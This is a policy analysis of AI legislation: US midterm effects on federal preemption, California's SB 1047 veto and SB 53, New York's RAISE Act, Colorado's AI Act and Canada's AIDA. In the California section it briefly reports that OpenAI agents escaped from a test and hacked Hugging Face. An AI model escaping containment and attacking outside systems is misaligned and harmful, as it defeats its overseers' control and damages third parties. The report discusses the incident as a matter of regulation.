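Democrats won both chambers on November 3 and will take control on January 3, 2027. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need only four Republicans to end a filibuster. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption.

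How much voters cared about AI is harder to say. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be right, because a voter may care a great deal about AI and still choose the party they would have chosen anyway.

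Legislators may pay more attention to the campaign money. Gage counts $27.9 million from political groups that side with the industry and generally want federal preemption, and $44.4 million from groups that favor stricter rules. Hashim argues that members of Congress will be less afraid of the industry's groups now that the largest one has lost the only competitive race it entered.

A majority that agrees on regulating AI may still disagree about how. In the discussion *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026), Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society said voters were clearly hostile to AI and data centers, but which policies they wanted was an open question. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen recalled that Congress's interest in regulation after ChatGPT had lasted about six months. He saw a new opening for regulation but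 expected a fight over it.

### The lame-duck session

The weeks after the election were preemption supporters' last chance for some time to work with friendly leaders in both chambers. But by early December, they do not appear to have publicly tried to attach preemption to a year-end bill.

The defense act for fiscal 2027 was a much less reliable vehicle for preemption than its predecessors. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* reported that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version on July 14 over the war with Iran. The House passed its version eight days later by only 216 votes to 212. Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed voter identification bill, to the bill before sending it to the Senate, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). In mid-October, *Important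 Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) could compare the House bill only with a Senate committee's version. Adding preemption would have given Democrats another reason to oppose a bill that already lacked their support.

The AI proposals linked to the defense act were narrower:

- Senators had sought an antitrust exemption for AI, which took on new significance during the safety debate in September, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Exemptions of this kind can let competitors cooperate without risking a lawsuit.
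- Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for limits on the Defense Department's own use of AI.
- On November 17, Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, asked Congress to leave out provisions that could harm the AI chip industry.

Congress had not finished the defense act by mid-November, so the fate of these measures depended on its final text and on whether it passed.

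Congress did pass one major compromise in the session. On December 1, the House accepted the Senate's version of a bill to speed up permits for pipelines, power plants and factories, and Trump signed it two days later. A contested bill could therefore still pass in four weeks, even with control about to change. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026) describes work on the subject throughout the two-year term. Negotiators from both parties accepted the permitting bill's text, while senators working on AI safety hadn't been able to introduce a bill by late September.

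### Settling before January or waiting

Supporters of preemption had the stronger reason to settle before January. From then on, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor, and they are likely to demand stricter rules in exchange for any limit on the states. Trump can veto a law he considers too strict, but that would leave in place the state laws the industry wants to escape. As Broadband Breakfast suggested in May, preemption may also become harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep adding laws that their supporters will defend.

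Some Republicans may still have preferred to wait. The party was divided on preemption, and those who wanted no federal safety rules could rely on the president to veto any that Congress passed. The executive order and the lawsuits also gave them a way to attack state laws without making concessions.

Most Democrats had good reason to wait, because they expected a better bargaining position within weeks and the states could keep regulating in the meantime. A federal deal in December would also have needed the approval of Johnson, the Senate's Republican leaders and Trump. Of these, only Trump's approval will still be needed from January, although Democrats will also need some Republican votes in the Senate.

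For safety advocates, the choice between a compromise in December and a strong bill in 2027 was closer, because waiting is risky if dangerous systems may arrive soon. Waiting also might not produce a strong law. If Congress had a 70% chance of passing one, and Trump had a 40% chance of signing it if it passed, the overall chance would be only 28%, even with the large Democratic majorities. An advocate who believed these figures should have accepted a December compromise worth a third as much as the strong law. No such compromise was on offer, though, so the choice was mostly theoretical.

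Democrats can't count on overriding a veto. That takes two-thirds of each chamber, so with the majorities Hashim described, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone voted. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill anyway, because he expects Trump to blame his advisers for the defeat and AI companies to soften their opposition to regulation. This is possible, but the election hadn't happened yet, and Trump had opposed regulation as recently as September.

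Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. A deal on that standard would probably have to include some preemption of state law, because Trump has asked for it since 2025 and can't get it without Congress. The new majority could offer to displace state rules on developing models in return for mandatory testing, and leave states free to regulate how people use AI. Democrats would then have to decide how much state authority to give up for Trump's signature, and whether the preemption should expire.

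## California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Federal preemption would displace state laws such as California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both.

### The California calendar

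The California Legislature sits in two-year sessions that begin in the December after an election. As in Congress, unfinished bills carry over from the first year to the second and lapse when the session ends. Each year also has its own deadlines. The table lists those in the California Legislature's *2024 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2022) and *2025 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2024) alongside the progress of SB 1047 and SB 53.

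| Step | 2024 deadline | SB 1047 | 2025 deadline | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | February 16 | February 7 | February 21 | January 7 |
| Vote in the first house | May 24 | May 21 | June 6 | May 28 |
| Fiscal committee in the second house | August 16 | Passed with changes | August 29 | Passed with changes |
| Last floor amendments | August 23 | August 22 | September 5 | September 5 |
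| Final votes | August 31 | August 29 | September 12 | September 13 |
| Governor's decision | September 30 | Vetoed September 29 | October 12 | Signed September 29 |

Many expensive bills fail in the fiscal committees. Each house's Appropriations Committee puts bills above a certain cost on a list called the suspense file, then decides on all of them at one hearing just before the deadline. It can pass a bill as written, pass it with cuts, or hold it, which usually ends its chances for the year. In late August 2025 the two committees voted on hundreds of bills in a single day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sacramento's To-Do List Before Sept. 12* (2025). Members don't debate each bill at that hearing, so sponsors and committee leaders negotiate the cuts privately beforehand.

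The deadline for final votes is much firmer in an election year. The state constitution bars the Legislature from passing most bills after August 31 of an even-numbered year, according to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*. In odd-numbered years the deadline is only a legislative rule, and in 2025 both houses suspended it to keep voting past midnight on September 12, as California Globe reported. The Senate's last vote on SB 53 is dated September 13. Leaders facing the constitutional deadline would probably have scheduled that vote earlier, but the example shows how much less leeway on timing negotiators have in an election year.

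### What the August deadlines did to SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

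The bill moved through the Senate easily in the spring. The Senate's fiscal committee put it on the suspense file on May 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), and released it ten days later, just before the deadline. The full Senate then passed it 32 to 1.

The Assembly's fiscal committee demanded more. The bill as it stood in July would have created a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers, and a new office is the kind of expense these committees look for. The successive official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show what the August amendments changed:

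- The Frontier Model Division disappeared. The attorney general would receive companies' reports, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve regulations.
- Developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. A signed statement was enough.
- The ban on release covered models that posed an unreasonable risk that they "will" cause critical harm, where it had earlier covered those that "can" cause it.
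- Annual outside audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028.

Most of these changes favored companies, but the earlier audits made the bill stricter. The last amendments came on August 22, one day before the deadline for amending bills on the floor, so the Assembly voted on a text that was six days old.

Opposition had also spread beyond the industry. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened against the bill, an unusual step for a state measure according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nancy Pelosi opposed it too. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* attributes such politicians' unease to fear of offending large technology companies. The Assembly still passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the amendments 30 to 9 the next day.

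Governor Newsom received SB 1047 on September 9, after legislators had left for their final recess. They could no longer amend the bill, so he had to accept or reject it as written. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each house. In the Assembly that is 54 votes, six more than the bill had won.

### The governor's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill also applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether it handled sensitive data or critical decisions. Finally, he said the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

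Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that rules for California alone "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's objection to the size threshold is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53 a year later. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it leaves out more of the small developers he had worried about. It also takes no more account of how people use a model than SB 1047 did. His complaints about strict standards and missing evidence better indicate what had to change.

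### The expert report and the second bill

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state write AI rules. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Li had publicly criticized SB 1047, so companies couldn't easily dismiss the group as supporters of the bill.

The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It recommended an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies publish how they manage risks and others can check what they publish. The group supported whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It drew partly on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which withheld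 evidence of harm while governments were deciding what to do.

The report also supplied some of the evidence Newsom had asked for on where AI was heading. It said the results of developers' own tests had become more worrying since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that they were needed. The group called thresholds imperfect but often necessary, which partly answered Newsom's first objection.

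Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it in May as a modest bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On July 9, three weeks after the final report, he added transparency requirements for the largest developers, citing the group's recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Because the Senate had already passed the bill, the new requirements could still become law that year. A bill introduced after the report would have missed the February deadline for new bills by four months.

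Legislators also cut this bill back at the August and September deadlines. The Assembly's fiscal committee narrowed it on August 29, and the Assembly amended it again on September 5, the last day amendments were allowed. The Senate approved the amended bill 29 to 8.

### What changed in the text

The table compares the final version of SB 1047 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) with SB 53 as signed (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025).

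| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and no release of unreasonably risky models | None |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down a model promptly | None |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Transparency | Publish a safety protocol and audit reports, with redactions | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model |
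| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, and contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm required |

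SB 53 dropped SB 1047's three strongest safety duties, which covered reasonable care, shutdown and audits. It also dropped the Board of Frontier Models and a requirement that data centers check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model. SB 53's penalties are also smaller. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train.

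Of SB 1047's provisions, the transparency requirements survived best in SB 53. SB 53 also added some duties, including regularly sending the state a summary of the catastrophic risks a company finds in models it uses internally. A company can choose what its safety framework contains, but the state can fine it for failing to follow the framework. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise little, but it must still publish its framework, which employees, customers and legislators can compare with those of its competitors.

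SB 53 protects whistleblowers less than the governor's announcement implied. Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job may not be protected, even though they could be the first to notice it.

### Why Newsom signed the second bill

The Legislature's support hardly changed between the two bills. The Senate's final votes were 30–9 for SB 1047 and 29–8 for SB 53, so what needs explaining is why the governor's decision changed.

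The simplest explanation for why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047 is that SB 53 required much less of companies. KQED described it as tailored to the industry's tastes, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying. This explanation fits Newsom's 2024 complaint about SB 1047's strict standards.

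Newsom also had the report he had asked for. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), says the law builds on the report's recommendations. In it, Wiener thanked Newsom's administration for working with him "to refine the legislation". The governor's office had therefore helped shape the text while legislators could still change it. It's impossible to separate the report's influence from that of the narrower bill, because Wiener took much of the bill's content from the report.

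Companies' positions changed less than the outcome did. The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto of SB 1047, saying the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024). Anthropic said in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53 outright shortly before the final votes. But OpenAI opposed SB 53 as well, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Some of the softening in companies' positions resulted from SB 53's weaker text, so it can't count as a separate cause of the different outcome.

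Newsom gave the lack of federal action as a reason for signing SB 53. The announcement says the law fills a gap left by Washington, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes a similar passage from his signing statement. Congress had no general AI law in 2024 either, but he could then point to the US AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on the same risks. By the time he signed SB 53, President Biden's executive order on AI was gone, the institute had new priorities, and Congress had considered blocking state laws without replacing them, so California had much less reason to expect federal rules.

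The effect of the 2024 presidential election is more speculative. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 five weeks before election day, when prominent Democrats were urging him to veto it and the party was relying on donations from the technology industry. No public record shows that this affected his decision. He signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, so the election evidently didn't stop him from regulating AI in general, but it could have made him more cautious about the one bill that the largest companies were fighting.

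Commentators also considered Newsom's ambitions, and CalMatters (2025) asked whether he would veto more bills to build a moderate image as he turned toward national politics. But if ambition explains his veto of SB 1047 in 2024, it should have weighed at least as heavily in 2025, when he signed SB 53. Ambition could account for either decision equally well, so it isn't a very useful explanation. Vetoes are also fairly common in California, and Newsom rejected nearly 16% of the bills he received in 2024.

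The best-supported explanation for the governor signing SB 53 is therefore that the bill's content had changed, with his involvement before the final vote and the federal retreat also contributing. We cannot know whether he would have signed SB 53's text in September 2024, because the legislature had not sent it to him.

### Whether the veto was a loss

In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), one of SB 1047's sponsors said the veto forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity" to put guardrails on AI. SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025, a year before SB 53, and its audits would have begun in January 2026.

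Their case grew stronger in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pho, the state said the hack fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting, and Wiener said Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. But OpenAI would have had to report the hack only if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and the company could have argued that it didn't.

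Some see the veto as a step forward because of what followed. The bill's sponsors called the veto a setback but said SB 1047 had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024)). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, calls SB 53 a critical first step that inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. A law with heavier duties might not have done so. That assessment comes partly from people who worked on the 2025 report, and it also says California must strengthen outside evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents.

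The two views rest on different comparisons. The veto was a loss compared with Newsom signing SB 1047, because California got weaker duties a year later. The loss would be smaller if Congress or the courts would have struck SB 1047 down, which is possible but can't be proved. But the failed attempt was better than Wiener never proposing the bill, since it led to the expert group and gave legislators a text to cut down. A vetoed bill can therefore help its supporters even if the veto itself doesn't.

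California has since recovered a small part of what it gave up. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up independent organizations to assess AI systems, but Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Chen (2026) reported the request in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* on August 22, nine days before the constitutional deadline for final votes. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that on September 18, when legislators could no longer pass an ordinary bill, Newsom instead ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. When the next two-year session opens on December 7, legislators can introduce a bill to restore the lost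 duties.

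## New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's AI Act after they passed

New York's governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it the next year. Kathy Hochul did this in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for advanced AI. Newsom had to sign or veto SB 1047 as written because California's legislature had already adjourned. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a law on AI discrimination in May 2024 without first agreeing with legislators on the changes he wanted. They postponed the law once, then replaced it before its requirements took effect.

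### Bargaining before signature in New York

New York's governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill while the legislature is in session, and 30 days when it is not. But that period starts only when legislators deliver the bill to her. They pass hundreds of bills by June and send them over in batches until December, usually in consultation with the governor's staff. A bill's sponsors often accept the wait, because a governor who gets a bill before she is ready may veto it.

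By December the legislature can't easily amend a bill it passed in June, so the governor and legislators use a chapter amendment. (Each signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws.) They agree on changes, the governor signs the original bill, and legislators enact the changes in a second bill after they return in January. Legislators could break the agreement after the governor signs, leaving the original law in place, but they have a strong reason not to because they will need the governor's signature on hundreds of other bills.

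New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed cutting it back (Ha, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, 2025). She signed it on December 19 on the basis of an agreement with the legislature (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In her approval memo, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

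Legislators introduced the promised amendments on January 6, 2026, and finished passing them on March 11. Hochul signed them on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird had calculated that the original act would take effect on March 19. If so, the stricter original text was in force for eight days. Few companies would have planned around it, because lawyers were already treating the agreed version as the real law. For example, National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), published two weeks after Hochul signed the original act, analyzed the promised text instead of the enacted one.

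The six-month wait also gave Hochul a model to copy. When the RAISE Act passed, California's SB 53 did not yet contain its transparency rules for large developers. SB 53 was law by December, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended RAISE Act follows it closely. If Hochul had had to decide in June, she could have signed or vetoed the bill, but she could not have asked for amendments based on those rules.

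### What the amendments changed

| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Test for the heaviest duties | Spending on computing power | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
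| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after signature | January 1, 2027 |

The original thresholds come from MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and the penalties from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

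The largest loss was the ban on releasing dangerous models, the only duty that could have kept a model off the market. It resembled the ban in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. The final law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they write it themselves.

The RAISE Act kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than the 15 days California usually allows. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that losing control of a model counts as an incident when it causes death or bodily injury, so an escape that hurts nobody might go unreported. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law.

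The RAISE Act counts as passed but weakened under the categories used for the other cases, though the amendments strengthened it in some places. They created an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services with power to write rules, and they required developers to disclose who owns them. The office opened registration on November 10, 2026, and large developers have until January 1 to register.

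### Colorado's law and the promise to fix it

Colorado's regular legislative session is limited to 120 days a year. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic leader in the Senate, introduced his AI bill on April 10, 2024, with four weeks left. It passed on May 8, the session's last day, with final votes of 41 to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

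Colorado's AI Act covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It would have required developers of these systems, and the businesses using them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses would also have had to assess each system's effects, run a risk-management program and let people appeal. The duties were to start on February 1, 2026.

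Polis's administration had asked Rodriguez to set up a task force instead. Rodriguez had written the bill with a Connecticut senator, but Connecticut's governor threatened a veto as the Colorado bill neared its final votes, leaving Colorado to act alone. Polis signed it on May 17 "with reservations" (The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, 2024). He praised the long lead time and wanted people to use it to "fine tune the provisions" (Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024). In June he, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised in a joint letter to address some of the concerns about the law (IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*).

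### The failed repair and the special session

A task force met after the 2024 session but found little common ground. On April 28, 2025, nine days before the next session ended, Rodriguez introduced a bill to amend Colorado's AI Act. It would have delayed the most demanding duties until 2027 and exempted companies with fewer than 100 workers, instead of fewer than 50. Technology companies still opposed it. One chief executive called it "a last minute, poorly executed patch", according to The Colorado Sun (2025), while a union lobbyist said the industry had been offered 90% of what it wanted. On May 5, a committee voted 5 to 2 to shelve the bill at Rodriguez's request.

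Polis, Weiser and several members of Congress asked legislators that day to delay the law until January 2027. At about 10:30 the next night, Representative William Lindstedt tried to add the delay to an unrelated bill on the attorney general's duties. The bill needed preliminary approval before midnight, because Colorado requires the final vote on a later day and only one day remained in the session. Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, talked for most of an hour and then offered more amendments. She was still discussing one at midnight, when the bill died (The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025)).

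Titone said one delay would lead to others. She argued that companies had already had plenty of time, and that if they kept getting more, "they're going to try to repeal the law".

Polis called a special session for August, mainly to close a $750 million budget shortfall, and put the AI law on its agenda. Negotiators reached a tentative deal on a Sunday night, but The Colorado Sun reports that it fell apart by Monday morning over how liable developers and users of AI should be for discrimination. Rodriguez then cut his bill down to a delay, and Titone took her name off it in protest. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) changed February 1 to June 30, 2026, throughout the law without changing its duties. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 2, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*.

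The new date fell about seven weeks after the end of the 2026 regular session, so legislators had given themselves one full session to agree on a replacement. The 2024 law would apply if they failed.

### The replacement in 2026

A working group of legislators and officials from the governor's and attorney general's offices tried to break the deadlock (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 law in xAI's lawsuit (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Rodriguez introduced the replacement four days later. The House passed it 57 to 6 on May 9, and the Senate held its final vote, 34 to 1, on May 12, the day before the session had to end (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on May 14.

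The replacement applies to technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, schooling, housing, lending, insurance, health care and government services. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets out these main duties, all starting on January 1, 2027:

- Developers must tell the businesses that use their systems what the systems are for, what kinds of data trained them and what their known limitations are.
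- A business must tell people that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, it must explain the system's role within 30 days.
- That person can correct false data and ask a human to reconsider the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".
- Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly don't have to get this chance.

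Colorado's replacement law drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programs. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that the bill removed important safety and testing requirements. People harmed by discrimination can still sue under older civil rights law, and the replacement voids contracts that would shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to someone else.

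The repeal had causes other than the delay. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also cites growing concern about overregulation, the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's agreement to postpone its own rules. The court order gave the 2024 law's supporters another reason to settle, since the law might not have been enforceable on June 30 anyway. Even Titone put her name on the replacement. But without the special session's delay, the 2024 law would have taken effect on February 1, 2026, before both the court order and the EU agreement.

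### Comparing the two kinds of late change

Hochul and Polis had similar complaints, but Hochul settled hers while she could still veto the bill. Legislators introduced the amendments 18 days after she signed, which suggests the two sides had already agreed on most of the text. Polis got only a general promise after he had given up his veto. Any change then needed a majority in both chambers, and the business groups, unions and consumer advocates had to agree on wording that nobody had yet written.

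Polis had less time to bargain than Hochul, who had half a year, because Colorado's governor has 30 days to act on bills that arrive at the end of a session. Polis could still have asked for a written text in that time, or vetoed the bill, as Connecticut's governor had threatened to do with that state's bill.

Negotiations before the governor signed New York's law settled its terms about nine months after it passed, while Colorado's took two years to settle. Both laws are due to take effect on the same day, more than two and a half years after Colorado's bill passed. Supporters of the New York law also gained a governor with a stake in the result. In September 2026, Governor Hochul said the state could go further and require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

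Both routes weakened the laws in similar ways. New York dropped its ban on dangerous releases and Colorado dropped its duty of reasonable care, leaving mostly a duty to disclose in both states. New York's bargaining was harder for the public to follow because Hochul and legislative leaders reached their agreement in private, while Colorado's legislators argued about their law in committee and on the floor.

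The number of opponents may explain the difference in speed more than procedure does. The RAISE Act applies to a few AI developers, while Colorado's law applied to any sizable business that used AI to hire or lend, and banks, school districts and universities joined technology companies in asking for changes to it.

### Whether a long gap helps

New York's experience is good evidence that agencies need time to prepare. The amendments that created the oversight office became law in March 2026, and Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September. Under the original start date, companies' duty to report incidents would have begun six months earlier. On November 17 the attorney general added a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

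Colorado had a longer gap and spent most of it arguing over the law. A year after Polis signed it, Weiser had still not begun to write rules. That made some sense, because state leaders had promised to rewrite the law, and any rules might soon be obsolete. Companies faced the same problem. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Colorado Replaced Its AI Law* says that companies that built compliance programs for the 2024 law now have more than they need. Companies that waited did better than those that prepared, as happened with the EU's AI Act.

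The length of the gap seems to matter less than whether the legislature meets during it.

| Colorado start date | When legislators chose it | Regular sessions before that date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2026 | May 2024 | All of 2025 and the start of 2026 | Postponed |
| June 30, 2026 | August 2025 | All of 2026 | Law replaced |
| January 1, 2027 | May 2026 | None | Still due to start |

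The third date falls before the 2027 session opens, so legislators can't postpone the law again without another special session. New York's legislature usually sits until June, so it had about two months after March 2026 to reopen the RAISE Act, but it kept the January date. By then the governor and legislators had agreed on the text, whereas Colorado's leaders had never agreed on the text of the 2024 law.

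The 21-month lead time probably helped opponents repeal the 2024 law, but a shorter one might not have saved it. The long lead time probably helped the bill become law, since Polis valued it and might have vetoed the bill without it. If the law had taken effect within months, businesses would also have had to comply before the state had explained how, and their complaints could have led to an even faster repeal.

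Businesses are already asking for more time to comply with the replacement law. The attorney general's final rules are due by January 1, the same day the duties begin, so companies may see them only shortly before they have to comply. In October the US Chamber of Commerce asked that duties under the rules start at least 12 months after the rules are published (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Weiser's department kept the January date but said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber replied that such a statement doesn't bind future decisions. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

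The courts could still change the date Colorado's new AI law takes effect. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit might delay the new law too. On November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still listed the effective date as January 1.

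## Bills that lapse with a parliament: Canada, South Korea and the United Kingdom

AI bills in Canada and South Korea expired before a final vote, whereas New York and Colorado revised AI laws that had already passed. South Korea passed a law within seven months of losing its bill, while Canada still has no general AI law. The UK's Online Safety Bill never expired, but it took four and a half years and four prime ministers to go from policy paper to law.

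### Canada's AI bill

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA, would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The government introduced it in June 2022, hoping to create what *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) calls a comprehensive framework. AIDA was one of three acts in Bill C-27. The others were a new privacy law for businesses and an act creating a tribunal for privacy cases, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

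Many people were surprised to find AI rules in a privacy bill, and there had been no significant consultation on them, according to Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*. The government had some reason to combine the subjects, since AI systems often use personal data and one bill takes up less of the House's time than two. But combining them meant that no part could advance without the others. The House voted on the AI part separately in April 2023, then sent the whole bill to one committee, which worked through it in order and never reached AIDA, the last part.

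The committee began hearings in September 2023, 15 months after the bill was introduced. By then ministers were rewriting AIDA. The original text left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, so nobody could tell which systems it covered. It also predated ChatGPT and had no rules for general-purpose AI. The industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed to fix both problems by listing seven kinds of high-impact use, such as hiring and health care, and adding duties for general-purpose systems. He sent the committee the full wording at the end of November, after witnesses had spent two months discussing the original text.

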